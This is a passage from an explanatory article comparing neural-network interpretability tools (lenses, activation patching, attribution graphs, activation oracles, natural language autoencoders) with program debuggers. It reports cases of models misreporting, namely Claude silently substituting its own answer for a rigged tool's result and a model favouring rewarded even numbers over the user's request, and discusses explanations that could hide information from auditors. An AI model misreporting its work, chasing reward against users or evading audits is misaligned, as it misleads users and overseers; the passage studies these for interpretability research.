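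The dispute is partly about what counts as one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria in use, such as responding to a coherent set of inputs, having a short description, or playing a single causal role, and notes that a unit can meet one and not another. This may partly explain why an earlier version of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* concluded that SAE features were much easier to interpret than neurons. That version judged both features and neurons by the text that activated them, while Goodfire mainly looks at what neurons do in the network.

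Both sides may also be right about different parts of a network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, because many features have to share it. She doesn't expect it in the neurons, where she thinks interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, researchers could name the neurons directly but would still need something like a dictionary for the information that passes between layers.

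Neurons have the practical advantage of being part of the model, so two people who examine the same model will always find the same ones, and nobody has to train an SAE first. So far, they have been moderately useful as detectors. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

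### A recorded name and an inferred label

Better units would make labels more accurate, but the labels would still be inferred from observation, unlike the names in a debugger. Suppose someone without the source code watches a corrected copy of the invoicing program process fifty orders, each for a single item. The price equals the total in every order, so they might label address 1000 "total". The label fits everything they have seen, but they will find that it is wrong when the program processes an order for three items. A compiler can't make this mistake, because it put the price at address 1000 itself and kept the name the programmer had chosen.

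A compiler's records of variables can be wrong, as happens with optimised programs, but a programmer can still check the source code to see what a variable was. A neural network has no equivalent to check, so a label for a feature or neuron remains a hypothesis that people can only test on more examples.

Labels that describe when a neuron is active can also miss what it does. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", whether the prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label doesn't mention John, so someone who searched the labels for that name to find out why the model had answered "John" would miss the neuron. Cammarata gives a similar example of a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often active because the word "boat"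 was about to appear, but the labelling tool had considered only the preceding text.

A wrong label can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose the hospital from the first section gives its doctors a tool that displays labelled features. A doctor enters the record of a patient whose penicillin allergy was left out of the model's summary, and a feature labelled "drug allergies" becomes active. The doctor concludes that the model detected the allergy and that the fault must lie in the instructions for writing summaries.

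But suppose all the excerpts used to write the label came from records with the heading "Allergies:", and the feature actually responds to the heading. It would then activate on "Allergies: none known" but not on "came out in hives after penicillin as a child". The label could still have an excellent detection score, because random text rarely contains allergies or that heading, so the right and wrong labels make the same predictions for nearly every excerpt.

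An interpretability researcher might suspect this and try both sentences. The doctor could try them just as easily, and would probably think of better ones, but only if the tool shows the excerpts behind a label and accepts new text. If it shows only the words "drug allergies", the label looks as definite as `lim = 5` does in dbx. Even if the label is right, the doctor would learn only that the feature was active, not whether it affected the summary. To find that out, someone has to change the feature while the model is running.

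## Can a network be paused, traced and changed mid-computation?

A neural network is easier to pause partway through its work than most programs. It computes its layers in a fixed order, and a researcher running a private copy can pause it without interrupting service to customers. The researcher can stop after any layer, read every number exactly, change some of them and let the network continue. Researchers also don't need a tool like rr to repeat a failure. Although a chatbot picks its words partly at random, running the same text through the model again produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences.

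Researchers do this with hooks. A hook is a function that a user attaches to a chosen place in the network. When the computation reaches that place, the hook receives the activation. It can save a copy, or it can return different numbers for the next layer to use instead. TransformerLens, a Python library that the researcher Neel Nanda released in 2022, gives these places standard names, so the same name refers to the matching place in every model it supports. With nnsight, a library from a group at Northeastern University, users write code as if an activation were an ordinary variable, and the library takes care of the hooks. (It can also run the code on large models hosted elsewhere, through the National Deep Inference Fabric.) The steps correspond closely to a session in dbx:

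| Step | dbx | Network (pseudocode) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose where to stop | `stop at 10` | `at layer 20, last token:` |
| Read a value | `print i` | `print(activation)` |
| Change it | `assign i = 5` | `activation = new_numbers` |
| Continue | `cont` | `finish the run` |

In dbx, `print i` displays a number whose meaning the programmer knows. Printing an activation from a network, though, displays a vector like (0.31, −1.07, 0.02, …), with thousands of numbers and no debug information. It is also hard to know where to pause the network. A 1,000-token hospital record produces 60,000 of these vectors in a 60-layer model, and there is no source code to help choose which one to look at.

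### Turning a paused activation into words

The simplest way to read an activation is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation by a fixed table of weights to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to an activation from any earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers, and produces a ranked list of tokens for that layer. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), researchers have used such lenses to show that a model refines its prediction gradually from layer to layer, and that some models pass through something like English before answering in another language.

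The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. This is roughly true in late layers but not in early ones, where the lists are often gibberish. The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how small changes to the activation *h* at layer ℓ and token *t* affect the final layer, both at that token and at every later token *t*′. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

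*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>

The lens reads an activation by multiplying it by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and then applying the model's usual last step. The logit lens is the special case in which *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> leaves the activation unchanged.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the last step uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "eight". At a middle layer the activation is (1, 3), so the logit lens ranks "eight" first. But if the later layers usually swap the two numbers, *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> turns (1, 3) into (3, 1), and the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first.

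The lens can show steps that never appear in a model's answer, much as stepping through a program shows a variable changing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The number 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the layers, and 42 did so at about 79%. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers.

The lens is less reliable than such neat results can make it look. It has entries only for single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. If the hospital's engineer saw "penicillin", "allergy" and "none" in a list, they couldn't tell from those words alone whether the patient was allergic to penicillin or had no allergies. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and some later ones also make no sense.

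Outside tests have had mixed results. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, reports that a team reproduced several of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting explanations but less useful for confirming them, and expects it to miss some concepts and report others wrongly. One commenter tested whether the lens could detect a model's hidden use of hints. It scored 0.746, while counting words scored 0.690, and the gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. The lens did badly on the much smaller GPT-2. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the correct answer ranked in the hundreds or thousands at most layers, and that the logit lens outperformed the J-lens at all 11 layers tested.

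In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. They explain that some tokens add a lot of noise to the average. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each one, which mostly means discarding the bad ones. It also changes how the Jacobians are calculated and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did. They call the work preliminary, and the lens still produces a list of single tokens.

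Even a correct reading doesn't show that the model is using the concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction in its activations with "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had listed "Spanish" during both tasks, but only the first depended on it. Researchers therefore change activations as well as read them, because a model can represent a concept without using it for the task being studied, just as a program can hold a value in memory that doesn't affect the result a programmer is investigating.

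### Changing an activation

The simplest kind of change is steering, which adds a direction *v* to an activation:

new *h* = *h* + α*v*

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. The direction can come from a lens, an SAE or the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts. With a natural language autoencoder, it can also come from editing a written description of the activation.

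Gurnee and colleagues mostly used a swap, which exchanges the amounts of two directions in an activation and leaves the rest unchanged. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that also had an unstated middle step, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

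Swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had worked out the number. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" direction already contains a bit of "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. The reviewer found this persuasive, although for some prompts in Qwen the two swaps worked about equally well.

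When a programmer sets `i` to 5 in dbx, the variable holds 5 and nothing else changes. Steering is less precise because a direction found by a lens only approximates the concept. Removing the direction may leave part of the concept behind, and adding a lot of it also adds a lot of whatever else it contains. If α is too large, the activation may be unlike any that the model normally produces, and the model may break. If a researcher suppresses the word "test" and the model no longer mentions being tested, the researcher may only have stopped it from using the word.

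Activation patching avoids some of these problems by copying in numbers that the model itself produced on another prompt. Suppose the hospital's engineer wants to know where the model keeps the fact that a patient is allergic to penicillin. The engineer writes two records that differ in one word, "Penicillin gave her hives as a child" and "Penicillin gave her relief as a child", and ends both with "Known allergies:". The engineer then runs the second record again, but at one layer and token replaces the activation with the one from the first record. The model's scores for the next word might be these:

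| Run | Score for "penicillin" | Score for "none" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hives" | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| "relief" | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| "relief", with one activation from "hives" | 13 | 10.5 | 2.5 |

The patching score is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the copied activation closes:

(2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

A score of 0 means the activation made no difference, and a score of 1 means it was enough to restore the first answer completely. The engineer repeats this for every layer and token to map where the information is at each stage.

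The map depends on which records the engineer chooses. "Hives" and "relief" differ both in whether there was an allergy and in whether the effect was pleasant, and the copied activation carries both differences. To separate them, the engineer would need another record in which penicillin had an unpleasant effect that was not an allergy, such as a bad taste.

### When another part of the network takes over

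The opposite test is to remove something and see whether the answer changes. If a programmer deletes a line and the program still gives the right total, the line probably wasn't needed to compute it, but the same reasoning often fails for neural networks.

In 2022 researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found that several attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, copied the name "Mary" to the end. When they disabled these heads, other heads that had previously done little copied the name instead, and the model still mostly got the answer right.

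Suppose two heads produce the 4-point difference in the "hives" record, with head A adding 3 points and head B adding 1. If the engineer removes A, B's contribution might rise to 3.6 points. The total would then fall by only 0.4, so A would look almost irrelevant even though it normally adds most of the difference. The engineer would discover A's importance only by removing both heads, which brings the difference down to zero. But a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs to try, and a backup may involve more than two heads.

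Programs can have backups too, such as a second server that takes over when the first fails, but engineers add these and can usually identify them. In a network, training produces the overlap without any record of it, and such overlap seems to be very common. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found several paths working in parallel for almost every prompt they examined in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A test that removes one part is therefore better at showing that the part matters than that it doesn't.

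### How an attribution graph is built

Patching shows where information is, but not how one step leads to the next. For that, researchers use attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the estimated causal influence between features on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them in four stages:

1. **Train a replacement.** Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE rebuilds an activation, while a transcoder predicts what a layer's neurons will output from what goes into them. It does this with features that are mostly inactive, and each feature can contribute to the output of all later layers. The replacement model uses these features instead of the original neurons.
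2. **Correct it for one prompt.** The features don't reproduce the neurons exactly. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's for only about half the prompts. For the prompt they want to study, the researchers therefore add the missing amounts as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine which tokens the model draws information from, at their original values. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
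3. **Calculate the connections.** The influence of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight between them. If "Texas" has a strength of 2 and its weight to "say Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 1. All the contributions to a feature add up to its total input.
4. **Prune.** The full graph can have millions of connections, so software removes the parts that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation.

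The software counts both direct and indirect influence to decide what to prune. Suppose "Dallas" provides 60% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" provides 50% of the input to "say Austin". The influence along this path is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If "Dallas" also provides 10% of the input to "say Austin" directly, its total influence is 0.4. If *A* is the table of all the direct shares, the total influence over paths of every length is *A* + *A*² + *A*³ and so on.

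### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital. The researchers looked at the text that activated each feature, gave the features labels and grouped similar ones by hand. In simplified form, the graph had these paths:

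```
Dallas  → Texas         → say Austin → "Austin"
capital → say a capital → say Austin → "Austin"
Dallas                  → say Austin → "Austin"
```

The first two lines are the two-step reasoning, and the third is a shortcut. The model used both.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly changed "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital.

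In the most convincing test, the researchers swapped one state for another. They made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found its "California" features. Then they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Because the prompt still contained "Dallas", the model must have looked up the capital using something like the state. In other swaps, the researchers replaced Texas with places that aren't US states, and some of these needed a stronger intervention.

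This example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also warn that finding nothing wrong this way would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Where the trail goes cold

Some of the failures come from fixing the attention patterns. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features for the letter B. The graph didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention patterns. Another prompt was a request for malicious software with its letters scrambled. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled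 words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal back to them.

A fault can also be something that didn't happen. The graphs include only active features, but Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and switch off for familiar names. If they switch off by mistake, the model may invent an answer, and the graph won't show the feature that should have stopped it. The hospital's doctor has the same difficulty in finding out why an allergy is missing from a summary. The Whyline could answer "why didn't" questions because the program's code listed everything it might have done. Ameisen and colleagues had to compare pairs of prompts instead, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the unknown "Michael Batkin", and concentrate on features active in at least one of them.

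Graphs can also leave out a step that did happen. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a tiny hand-built network that checks whether inputs *a* and *b* differ and inputs *c* and *d* also differ. Its first layer makes the two comparisons and its second combines them. The transcoder trained on this network reproduced every output perfectly, but it went straight from the inputs to the final answer. Training encourages this because activating another feature later on adds to the penalty, while having an already active feature contribute to more layers adds almost nothing.

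The evidence from real models is less direct. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence in graphs made with a cross-layer transcoder came from the first two layers, whereas graphs made with a separate transcoder for each layer spread the influence evenly across layers. A graph of the Dallas prompt that showed only the shortcut would not have proved that the model skipped Texas.

### Comparing a graph with a stack trace

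For the crash in `dumpcore`, dbx could read a two-entry stack trace from existing records. A pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and people have to label and group the nodes before it makes sense. Each graph also explains only one token, so a 200-token summary would need 200 graphs unless the engineer already knew which word to ask about.

A stack trace shows where a program was when it failed, but not why `ip` was empty. An attribution graph tries to show causes, as the Whyline's answers did. But the Whyline followed a recording of the program's actual steps, while an attribution graph is an estimate. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in their graphs and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change to the replacement model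 and the original, the results were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over many layers.

A stack trace is therefore good evidence by itself, while an attribution graph is a hypothesis that needs an experiment like the Sacramento swap.

### Tools called debuggers

Several research tools have combined these steps in one program, and two of them have "debugger" in their names. LM-Debugger, which researchers in Israel and at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2022, showed how GPT-2's prediction changed from layer to layer. It listed the words that the most active parts of each layer promoted, and users could switch those parts on or off and see how the prediction changed. OpenAI released Transformer Debugger, also for small models, in 2024. Users could investigate why a model predicted one token rather than another. The tool found the neurons, attention heads and SAE features responsible,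 displayed automatically written labels for them and let users disable them without writing code.

Both tools treated interactive inspection as debugging, but they lacked the replacement model that lets an attribution graph follow a chain of features through many layers. Outsiders gained access to this in 2025, when Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library and a Neuronpedia page where anyone can type in a prompt and explore its graph. The library, *circuit-tracer*, can also change features and show how the output responds. It is fast enough for interactive use. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), building a graph took a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Neuronpedia also offers the Jacobian lens for some open models.

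These tools have removed much of the programming, but each step still requires some judgement:

| Step | What software now does | What the user still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops at any layer and copies the activation | Which layer and token to look at |
| Read | Lists words or labelled features | Which entries are noise, and that an entry may have no effect |
| Change | Replaces or steers the activation and finishes the run | What to compare it with, how strong a change to make, and whether another part took over |
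| Trace | Builds and prunes a graph | How to group features, spot missing steps and design a test |

Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained user can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand it overall in one or two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm that understanding. They admit their interface takes time to learn. The hospital's doctor is unlikely to have that training or that much time for each faulty summary. But the doctor is well placed to write the pairs of records that patching depends on, because it takes medical knowledge to change whether a patient has an allergy while keeping everything else the same.

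## Can a network's internal state be translated into plain language?

Lenses and attribution graphs give users lists of words or labelled features, which users still have to interpret. A doctor who wants to know why a summary leaves out an allergy would rather ask a question and read the answer in sentences, as Whyline users could. Researchers have therefore trained language models to take another model's activation as input and write about it in English. Some of these models answer questions about the activation, while others describe it without needing one.

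### Models that answer questions about activations

*LatentQA* gave its name to the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. To learn the task, a model needs many activations paired with correct answers. Nobody has a list of such pairs, so researchers produce activations whose content they can partly predict. For example, they instruct a model to talk like a pirate, record its activations during a conversation, and pair them with the question "What is the assistant's tone?" and the answer implied by the instruction. They then train a second model on many such pairs.

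Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to train a model that could answer any question about any activation. They call such a model an activation oracle, and its input looks like this:

`Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?`

The first three question marks are placeholders for three activations from layer 18 of the model under study. Software scales each activation to the length of the oracle's own activation at that position and adds the two together. The oracle then writes an answer as any language model would. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on questions like the one about the pirate, on yes-or-no questions about texts, and on predicting up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The prediction task can use any text because it needs no labels.

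One test of the oracles used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word appeared nowhere in the prompt, and the oracle's training had included no activations from models altered in this way. This is impressive, but the oracle was still usually wrong. For one of the three kinds of secret in the study, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

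An oracle's answers can also be hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. Suppose the doctor asks whether the hospital's model recognised a drug allergy. The oracle might recover the words "hives after penicillin", infer an allergy, and answer yes, even if the hospital's model never made that inference. Other answers are too generic to check, as were about half of the free-text answers in a test cited by *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026).

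An oracle's answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question, for example from "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", could raise or lower scores by about 10%. When they asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, an oracle produced a made-up, unrelated story about memorable brand names. Their very simple training method probably made both problems worse. But any question hints at what the user expects, so a "yes" to a leading question is weak evidence.

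### How a natural language autoencoder works

Oracles are also little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes an activation without a question. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation *h* in place of one of the words. It writes four or five short passages of text, *z*.
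2. The reconstructor is a copy that ends at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the text *z* and produces its own version of the activation, *ĥ*.

Like an SAE, an NLA learns to rebuild activations, but it has to do so from English text instead of a few dictionary entries. Training makes the squared error as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the same measure they use for SAEs. Its formula uses the average activation, *h̄*:

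FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing that average gives a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for each activation. If the reconstructor produces (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the error for each is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the FVE is 1 − 0.18 / 0.5 = 0.64.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has not been trained on activations in place of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start, in which they give Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text and ask it to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

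After that, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write ones that lead to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor also learns from the same descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its original style. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### A reply in Russian and a rigged calculator

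Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" probably didn't trigger the Russian, because the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian at tokens before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

The researchers then looked at five such conversations, each with a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before the model started using it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model's internal state seemed dominated by the idea that the user's real first language was not English. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated some of the training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.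 They searched the training data for such examples and found them.

This is close to ordinary debugging, since it went from a strange output to a likely cause that people could look for. The researchers can read the training data without an NLA, so the discovery doesn't depend on the explanations being right. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be an even better test. It is hard to see what question would have led an oracle to the same idea unless someone already suspected it.

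In the second case, the user asked the model to use a code tool for a calculation whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used its own answer instead of the tool's.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem, and one for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the first had a stronger effect. This supports the explanations' account of where 491 came from.

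The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. This interpretation is reasonable, but the graph doesn't test it. The interpretation is based on where the explanations mentioned deception, and those explanations also contained invented details.

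### Why a good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

The reconstructor is trained to reproduce an activation's numbers, and it can often do that from a false description. Suppose the hospital's NLA describes an activation as "medical history, patient allergic to aspirin" when the recorded allergy is to penicillin. The reconstructor has learned roughly where activations for medical histories and drug allergies lie. Changing the drug may move its output only slightly, so training may do little to correct the mistake.

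*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested a released NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B by changing 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions to false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true figure is probably higher, because the test often missed topics that the activation was known to contain. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding their main words ruined it, so the reconstruction depended mostly on the gist.

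*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates two things a description might do: identify which activation it belongs to, and help a reader tell a true account of that activation from a false one. Denamganaï used an NLA's own reconstructor to rebuild an activation from each of two descriptions, then selected the description whose rebuilt activation was closer to the real one. This selected the right description over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the rival was the same description with a single claim changed, it selected the original only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the standard error (the typical size of chance variation in such a result) was 6.7 percentage points, so the reconstructor may have done no better than guessing.

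A weakness of the second test is that Denamganaï had to assume the NLA's original description was true. If a claim was already false before it was changed, there was no reason to expect the original to give a better reconstruction. The result still matters for anyone who relies on the details of these descriptions, because a human reader has neither the reconstructor's training with the verbaliser nor the real activation to compare against.

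Even a true description may not explain anything. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, return to the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, so a reconstructor might do equally well with either, but only the first shows how the model arrived at Texas. They argue that interventions are a better test, because a wrong explanation leads to a wrong prediction of how the model's output will change.

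In some interventions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the results as a steering direction. In one experiment, the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. They see this as evidence that the explanation had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may simply have acted like a new instruction. The experiment shows that the edited words correspond to something that affects the output, but that something could be described in terms other than belief.

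### How much of an explanation is true?

False claims are very common in NLA explanations. Researchers can check claims about the text the model was reading against the text itself. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, the NLA's explanation for a passage on Korean historical records named a real historical source that the passage didn't mention.

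Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two signs that a claim might be true:

- **Repetition.** They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.
- **Effect on reconstruction.** Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But this varied so much from case to case that they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on a single claim.

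They therefore recommend looking for recurring themes in the explanations. That was enough in the Russian case, where the language was a theme, but it helps the hospital's doctor less because a drug's name is a detail.

NLAs for smaller, openly available models seem to be worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released and found that between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. The researchers also retrained an NLA of their own. For a text in which Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, one of its explanations correctly conveyed that the passage was about somebody's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell".

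Another language model that saw only these explanations, not the text, correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about features like the text's topic or sentiment. It also picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. An explanation can therefore tell a reader a lot even when most of its specific claims are wrong.

More training doesn't seem to make explanations more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that reconstruction improved while the rate of false claims stayed about the same. In the three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, unsupported claims and writing faults became more common as reconstruction improved.

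*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B a warm start on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The NLA reached an FVE (fraction of variance explained) of 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of a normally trained one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even the normal NLA ended with only 7.6% plausible claims, down from 21% after the warm start. The NLA trained on false summaries may have scored so well partly because those summaries still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the passage about the last word matters most for reconstruction.

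The same researchers also found that training removes some kinds of nonsense. They added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start, and the NLA dropped the sentence within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement can still survive training if it helps the reconstructor.

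### Could the two parts develop a private code?

The verbaliser and reconstructor might learn private meanings for words. If the verbaliser always wrote "aspirin" for penicillin, the reconstructor could learn the substitution and the FVE would be excellent, but the text would mislead the doctor. Some of Anthropic's early NLAs, trained without the warm start, did produce garbled text while their FVE rose.

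Researchers can test for such codes by rewriting an explanation without changing its ordinary meaning. If the code depends on particular words or their order, the reconstruction should get much worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. Denamganaï also found no sign of a code in the one NLA tested.

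Dingeto did find codes in small artificial networks, where researchers know exactly what each activation contains. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on false statements. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, it relied much less on the false statements but still used the true ones. The released NLAs therefore seem free of strong codes so far, but nothing in the reconstruction loss prevents such codes, so each new NLA would need to be tested.

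### Attempts to make the explanations more reliable

One remedy is to reward true statements directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model check explanations against the text during a short final stage of training, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This made checkable claims considerably more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague, presumably because a vague claim is rarely false. The reward also can't directly improve claims about the model's own reasoning, since the text doesn't show whether those are true.

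Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs add anything by asking the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The explanations brought out information that the model had but couldn't report when asked. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so this advantage may be smaller for models that are good at reading. Mossing helped develop the original NLA method, so this isn't an outside assessment.

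Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task so that the reconstructor uses the explanation to remove noise from an activation. This can reward explanations for including information that doesn't improve a single best guess. Across three models, the change kept much of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of false claims, but didn't eliminate them.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that certain facts stay easy to read from its activations. A probe can then check an NLA's claims about those facts. On the small model Pythia-160M, the probe scored 0.96 at separating true claims from false ones, compared with 0.82 without the extra training (chance is 0.5). A hospital could use this for drug allergies, but someone would have to choose the facts in advance and have the right to retrain the model. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an outside commentary,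 warns that if developers rewarded a model during training for activations that produce harmless-looking explanations, the explanations would become less useful for audits.

Another obstacle is the amount of text an NLA generates. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining just one layer's activations for the hospital's 1,000-token record would take about half a million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average activation over a stretch of text instead. This helped reveal that a model was making something up over several sentences, but it tended to hide a secret word that showed clearly at only one token.

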